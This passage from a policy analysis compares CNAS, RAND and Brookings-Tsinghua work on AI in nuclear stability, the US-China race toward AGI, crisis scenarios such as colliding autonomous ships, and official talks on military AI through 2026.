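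He doubts that AI will soon expose hidden forces. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country, send their locations to its own forces and hit them before they moved. At sea, the sensors would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI, and communicating underwater is difficult.

This mostly agrees with RAND's recent work on hiding. The Russian case also fits Horowitz's argument, since a country that doubted its ability to retaliate turned to a nuclear-armed drone. But the security of a country's forces is hard to separate from AI, because Russia's doubts came partly from fear of American technology, and progress in AI could give other countries similar doubts. Horowitz accepts that tracking would be a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. He illustrates the disagreement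 among experts with a 2017 survey of AI researchers, but AI has generally advanced faster than forecasts from that period predicted.

Horowitz's argument is more awkward for CNAS. The United States can easily promise to keep humans in control because it is relatively confident that its submarines could retaliate. Horowitz himself points out that the countries most likely to automate are the least willing to make that promise. *Averting AI Armageddon* treats China's buildup as a source of volatility, but his reasoning suggests that a larger arsenal might also make Beijing more confident and less interested in risky automation. These could both be true, since a three-way rivalry is harder to manage even if each country feels able to retaliate. It would still be a mistake for Washington to try to make Chinese missiles easier to find and then expect Beijing to be cautious about AI.

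Horowitz admits that there is almost no evidence about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. He expects people to trust new AI too much at first, then too little, before experience corrects them. The early period is the most dangerous because officers may stop looking for the AI's mistakes. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of an American attack was a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system might have believed the warning.

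### RAND on the race to AGI

In the nuclear debate, a country might strike first because it fears losing its missiles, while in the AGI debate it might do so because it fears that a rival is about to gain overwhelming power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this second fear could be a source of stability, because countries would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, and no country would make a bid it expected others to sabotage. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

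Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal the same month in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Mueller also describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protect AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards such as shared technology. Threats of retaliation are the least dependable against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. This seriously weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence, since everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a failed AI training run could result from either a hack or an ordinary bug.

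Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a related plan, whose name recalls a nuclear power's ability to "ride out" an attack and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, perhaps by spreading data centers across many sites, and to develop defenses against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The plan is meant to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

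Two other RAND studies use game theory to explain why the race is hard to stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race and take fewer precautions. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives a larger reward than the other. Racing makes the resulting AGI more dangerous.

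Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 20. If both countries race or neither does, each has an equal chance of coming first. A country that races alone has an 80 percent chance. If a country that raced builds the AGI, both countries lose points for the extra danger. The table gives one country's average score.

| What the countries do | Score if the danger costs each country 20 | Score if it costs each country 100 |
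|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country races and its rival is careful | 68 | 4 |
| This country is careful and its rival races | 20 | −44 |
| Both race | 40 | −40 |

When the danger lowers scores by 20, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and score 40, although they would have scored 60 if both were careful. When the danger lowers scores by 100, each country should be careful if it expects the other to be, so an agreement could last. But a country that expects its rival to race will still do slightly better by racing. This matches Abraham and colleagues' main result that greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

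In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage as an option. In the simplest version of his model, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, yet both countries choose to sabotage each other. The possibility of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" or a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes its developers' control. His results give reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, because the countries in his model carry it out.

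These models explain a trap clearly, but they can't show that the United States and China are in it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and dangers the same way. Mueller's chapter, like Geist and Lohn's earlier study, emphasizes how much depends on what leaders believe, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may believe very different things.

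### Where CNAS disagrees about AGI

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing that is not yet, and may never become, the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If China isn't racing as hard as Americans think, an all-out American effort to win could prompt it to race harder.

CNAS also doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance. A country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, James Fearon similarly argues that even AGI couldn't make a disarming nuclear first strike reliable, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys or change its plans at random. Leaders who accepted these arguments would see less advantage in building AGI first, and so have less reason to race.

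RAND has no single position on this. Its *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* begins with the possibility that AGI could suddenly provide a decisive weapon, such as the ability to cripple an enemy's computer networks in one strike. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage as one reason the race is dangerous.

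CNAS and RAND disagree mainly over what Washington should do. CNAS recommends talks with China about AGI, but it also wants to keep American technology from helping China's AI development. It recommends that officials run a scenario exercise on when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not depend on holding China back. Mazarr wants each side to reassure the other, which would be difficult if Beijing learned that American officials were rehearsing ways to stop its most advanced AI projects.

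An exercise does not commit officials to an attack, and they might finish it convinced that intervention would be a mistake. Preparing to steal AGI could even make an attack less tempting, because coming second would no longer seem permanent. Still, CNAS's plan works best if the United States can interfere with China's progress, while the RAND strategies work best if neither country can do much damage to the other's progress. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, RAND researcher Black (2026) is closer to a middle position. He recommends using both hard and soft power to manage the competition and avoid unintended escalation.

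### People and funders in common

The institutions' work on AGI overlaps in personnel and funding. Kahl, a co-author of *Averting AI Armageddon*, wrote a 2025 article with RAND's Jim Mitre about the several AI races between the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues thank Matheny, the founding director of CSET who later led RAND, for supporting their study. They list Open Philanthropy, the CNAS project's original funder, among the study's donors.

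Horowitz also has links to both institutions. He wrote a 2019 paper on AI and nuclear stability with Scharre and another co-author, and he helped edit the RAND and Perry World House collection. Carnegie Corporation partly supported his 2026 article and funded CNAS's earlier project on AI and international stability. His argument is a useful test of CNAS's and RAND's work, but it comes from the same small field.

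## How does the project relate to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue?

CNAS and the members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue work separately but want many of the same agreements between Washington and Beijing. The strongest link is Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, who has led the dialogue's American delegation and co-wrote a CNAS report on AI and nuclear weapons. CNAS authors mostly tell American officials what to seek from China, while the dialogue's members test ideas privately with Chinese experts.

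### How the dialogue works

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. The teams first met in Beijing that October and moved their meetings online during the pandemic. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants described their methods in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 14 rounds by June 2026.

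Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the first three rounds and kept them confidential. Fu and Allen (2020) later reported in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the teams had discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. They had also discussed whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, since corrupted data could make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones. Both teams accepted that AI-enabled weapons should follow international law and operate under human oversight. The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy.

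Early on, each team wrote private memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, thinks these were among its most useful products. If American officials believe that China doesn't understand how unreliable AI can be, they will expect China to deploy it without safeguards, and they may relax their own safeguards to keep up. A memo showing that Chinese experts know the dangers weakens that reasoning, although Chinese commanders may not share the experts' views.

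The delegations also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution began with simple hypothetical cases, written so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, at in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams to study how an AI-enabled mistake in a conventional war could escalate. The delegations took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers worried each side most.

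The glossary was harder to agree on. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, reported consensus on 25 terms but continuing disagreement over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the teams began publishing two lists that August, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, so the consensus evidently did not produce a single set of definitions. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define. This is a serious gap because most of the agreements the two countries have considered depend on human control.

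Think-tank reports can't easily provide this kind of knowledge, because Stokes has to infer Chinese thinking about military AI largely from speeches and strategy documents, while Schneider can watch Chinese experts react to an accident and ask them why. The dialogue also brought out different expectations about AGI. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to it, and Xiao Qian described a fierce debate among Chinese experts. Their comments fit CNAS's view that AGI is not yet a guiding goal for Beijing.

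But the privacy that helps people speak freely also makes the dialogue hard to judge. Public accounts of the war games leave out the moves, the outcomes and most of the disagreements. Most of these accounts come from participants and a funder, who have reasons to present the dialogue as a success. The participants also can't speak for their armed forces. When a journalist asked at the webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on the subject, while the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China.

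The dialogue is unofficial but has ties to government. Xiao and Zhu report that the organizers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. These ties give the members a way to influence policy, but may also make some of them more guarded.

### Sisson's model and the case of two colliding ships

The dialogue's most detailed public work on crises is a written exchange from late 2025 among four of its members. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, which may be an error engineers can identify, one they can't, or a natural distortion of signals. It can also begin when someone uses AI to disrupt or destroy a system, whether intentionally, accidentally or without authorization.

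In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, suggest a good test case in which an autonomous ship from country A collides with one from country B. The table works through one version of this crisis and adds measures that might help, drawn from CNAS and dialogue authors.

| Phase | What might happen | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A's software misjudges the other ship's speed, a solar storm disrupts navigation, or an officer orders a ramming | Shared testing principles; advance notice of exercises |
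| Action | A's ship turns across B's path | Rules for how autonomous ships behave near each other |
| Effect | B's ship sinks, with no crew aboard | Agreed definitions of accidental and intentional damage |
| Response | B asks for an explanation, or sends armed drones to guard the wreck | A set procedure for explaining accidents; human approval before any weapon fires |

B can observe only the action and its effect, so it might not be able to tell a software error or a solar storm from an order to ram, though they call for very different responses. A might not know the cause either, if its engineers can't explain what the software did. If B's armed drones then met A's salvage drones, another failure could start the cycle again.

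Sisson also offers three ways to decide which dangers governments should address first. They could multiply each danger's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios that could cause a crisis, or start with the technologies closest to military use. The first method gives no clear answer for the ships, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a collision is to cause a war. The other two would probably rank collisions high, since rival navies meet often and militaries already send drones into contested areas. But governments that cared most about severity would probably put errors in nuclear early warning first.

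Sisson accepts that there is no basis for thinking one method would prevent more crises than another. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to begin with technologies near deployment while watching for less mature ones that suddenly improve. He also wants militaries to keep detailed logs of AI errors. After a collision, one side could use its logs to show that a bug was the cause, but only if the other believed the logs were genuine.

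### What CNAS authors and Kahl both want

Kahl replied to Sisson with a list of practical steps, many of which resemble earlier proposals in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Horowitz and Scharre wrote that paper before the CNAS project began. Stokes and Remler's article is shorter and more political, but it covers some of the same topics.

| Subject | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Kahl, 2025 | Stokes and Remler, 2026 |
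|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all launch decisions | Also a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | Reaffirm human control and let experts work out the details |
| Testing | Publish testing processes and develop common standards | Exchange testing principles and documents, but not code | No specific proposal |
| Encounters between forces | An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems | Human approval for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Discuss accidents and whether rules of engagement need to change |
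| Notification | Share information about autonomous systems in disputed areas | Announce AI-enabled exercises and report safety lessons afterward | No specific proposal |
| Communication | Military talks and perhaps a hotline | Set procedures after accidents; protection against AI-generated fake messages | Use revived military talks to develop shared principles |

Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement suits the two ships best, because B can't inspect the software on A's ship but can see whether the ship keeps its distance. They model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. They also suggest that countries could program autonomous systems to fire only if fired upon. They acknowledge that incidents continued after the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998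 and 2014.

Horowitz and Scharre pay more attention than Kahl does to the risk that exchanging information about testing could make a rival's weapons more effective. They would share general information about how a military organizes its testing but withhold technical details. Kahl's offer of documents but not code is based on the same reasoning.

Stokes and Remler concentrate on why Trump should want to talk at all. They argue that diplomacy lets Washington tell Beijing how it would respond to particular actions, which can strengthen deterrence. They also think the United States would benefit if China refused to cooperate, because other countries would see which side was being difficult. This argument might persuade the White House, but it could lead Chinese officials to suspect that the talks were partly for show.

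### Verification, red lines and export controls

Kahl doubts that the two countries could verify limits on military AI. Inspectors would struggle to tell military software from civilian software, or a drone with AI from one without it. Giving them enough access to be sure could expose military secrets. He therefore favors steps that would be worthwhile even without verification. Horowitz and Scharre partly avoid the problem by choosing rules about visible behavior. Stokes and Remler say that China's poor record on earlier commitments, such as a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, calls for vigilance but shouldn't prevent talks.

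Sun argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because the person supposedly in charge often gives only formal approval and has little chance to intervene. It is unclear how China would meet this demanding standard. In the 2026 Tsinghua collection, Sun himself says that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes mutual transparency difficult in the near term.

The Chinese members also call for "red lines", but they use the term differently. Sun wants the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that are off limits, though he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao wants each country to identify areas too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding them. She is largely objecting that Washington treats too much technology as a security matter.

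CNAS authors Horowitz and Scharre also discuss limits, including keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas and banning uncrewed platforms that launch nuclear weapons. But they present these as ideas for further study, and their paper does not cover arms control for military AI in general.

The disagreement over export controls is deeper. Xiao reports that China sees American controls as an attempt to contain its AI development, while CNAS has recommended constraining China's progress in military AI. The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping the controls out of official AI talks. That would help the talks begin, but Beijing could reasonably ask why it should help make AI safer for a country that is trying to slow China's progress.

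Xiao says the two countries must first rebuild basic trust. R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, disagrees. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks depend on mutual interest, and Stokes and Remler largely agree with him. Cold War history supports their view, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on naval rules while they were still building weapons against each other. However, export controls can do damage. Xiao said at the webinar that new sanctions made the dialogue's own meetings harder to hold.

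Sun also differs from Stokes and Remler of CNAS on how fast to move. In 2026, Sun advised both governments to deepen the principles they already share before rushing into substantive military talks. Stokes and Remler want to start discussing conventional weapons now because militaries are already using AI to plan and target strikes.

### Kahl's two roles

In January 2025, Kahl said he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years. The next month, CNAS released *Averting AI Armageddon*, which Kahl co-wrote. CNAS's launch podcast, *Averting AI Armageddon with Colin Kahl and Jacob Stokes* (2025), introduced him as a Stanford scholar and former Pentagon official, without mentioning the dialogue. The link therefore seems to be Kahl himself rather than a formal partnership between the institutions. Because he co-wrote the paper, agreement between his list and CNAS's recommendations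 isn't independent support.

The other American members Brookings names in these publications include Allen, Meserole, Schneider, Sisson, Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center. Brookings does not identify any of those it names as CNAS staff. They are probably only part of the delegation over seven years, so other CNAS researchers could have taken part. CNAS has also worked with Chinese experts through its own unofficial talks, including those that produced its 22 testing practices.

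### Who can take credit for the 2024 statement?

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the webinar that the dialogue's members were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the two teams had already agreed on. The timing supports his account, since Brookings had described the teams' agreement before the first official AI talks in May 2024. The teams could also pass the idea to officials through their summary reports.

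Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped fund the dialogue, went further and said the progress came from the glossary. His claim is less convincing because the teams had agreed on the principle months before they published its first terms.

CNAS authors also have a claim to credit. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that nuclear powers agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. A month earlier, Fu and Allen had endorsed human oversight of AI-enabled weapons without singling out nuclear launch decisions. Horowitz may also have promoted the idea when he later worked at the Pentagon. But the idea was not original to CNAS either. Jack Shanahan, then the head of the Pentagon's AI center, had publicly rejected automated nuclear retaliation in 2019.

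None of this shows which source, if any, the negotiators used. Stokes and Remler credit "a year of grinding diplomacy", and officials probably deserve most of the credit for the statement. The dialogue's most plausible contribution was showing that Chinese experts would accept the principle, which a CNAS paper could not do alone. The statement may also have been fairly easy to accept. Horowitz and Scharre had predicted that most countries would sign such an agreement only if it matched what they already did.

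### Official talks up to December 2026

The Biden administration held one official meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. No further discussions had followed by the time Stokes and Remler wrote in May 2026.

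Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would focus on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, as Semafor reported. Stokes and Remler had a different priority, since they considered military AI the most tractable subject for the two governments.

In September, members of an unofficial US-China dialogue kept military risks on the agenda by urging both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held an AI dialogue around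 the time of Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Axios reported that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents, which could help with cases like the ship collision.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 principle far beyond nuclear weapons, as Stokes and Remler had hoped. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

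The word "involved" can be interpreted broadly. If an officer had approved the patrol on the morning of the ship collision, country A could claim that a human was involved. By Sun's standard, the officer would also have needed a real chance to stop the ship from turning.
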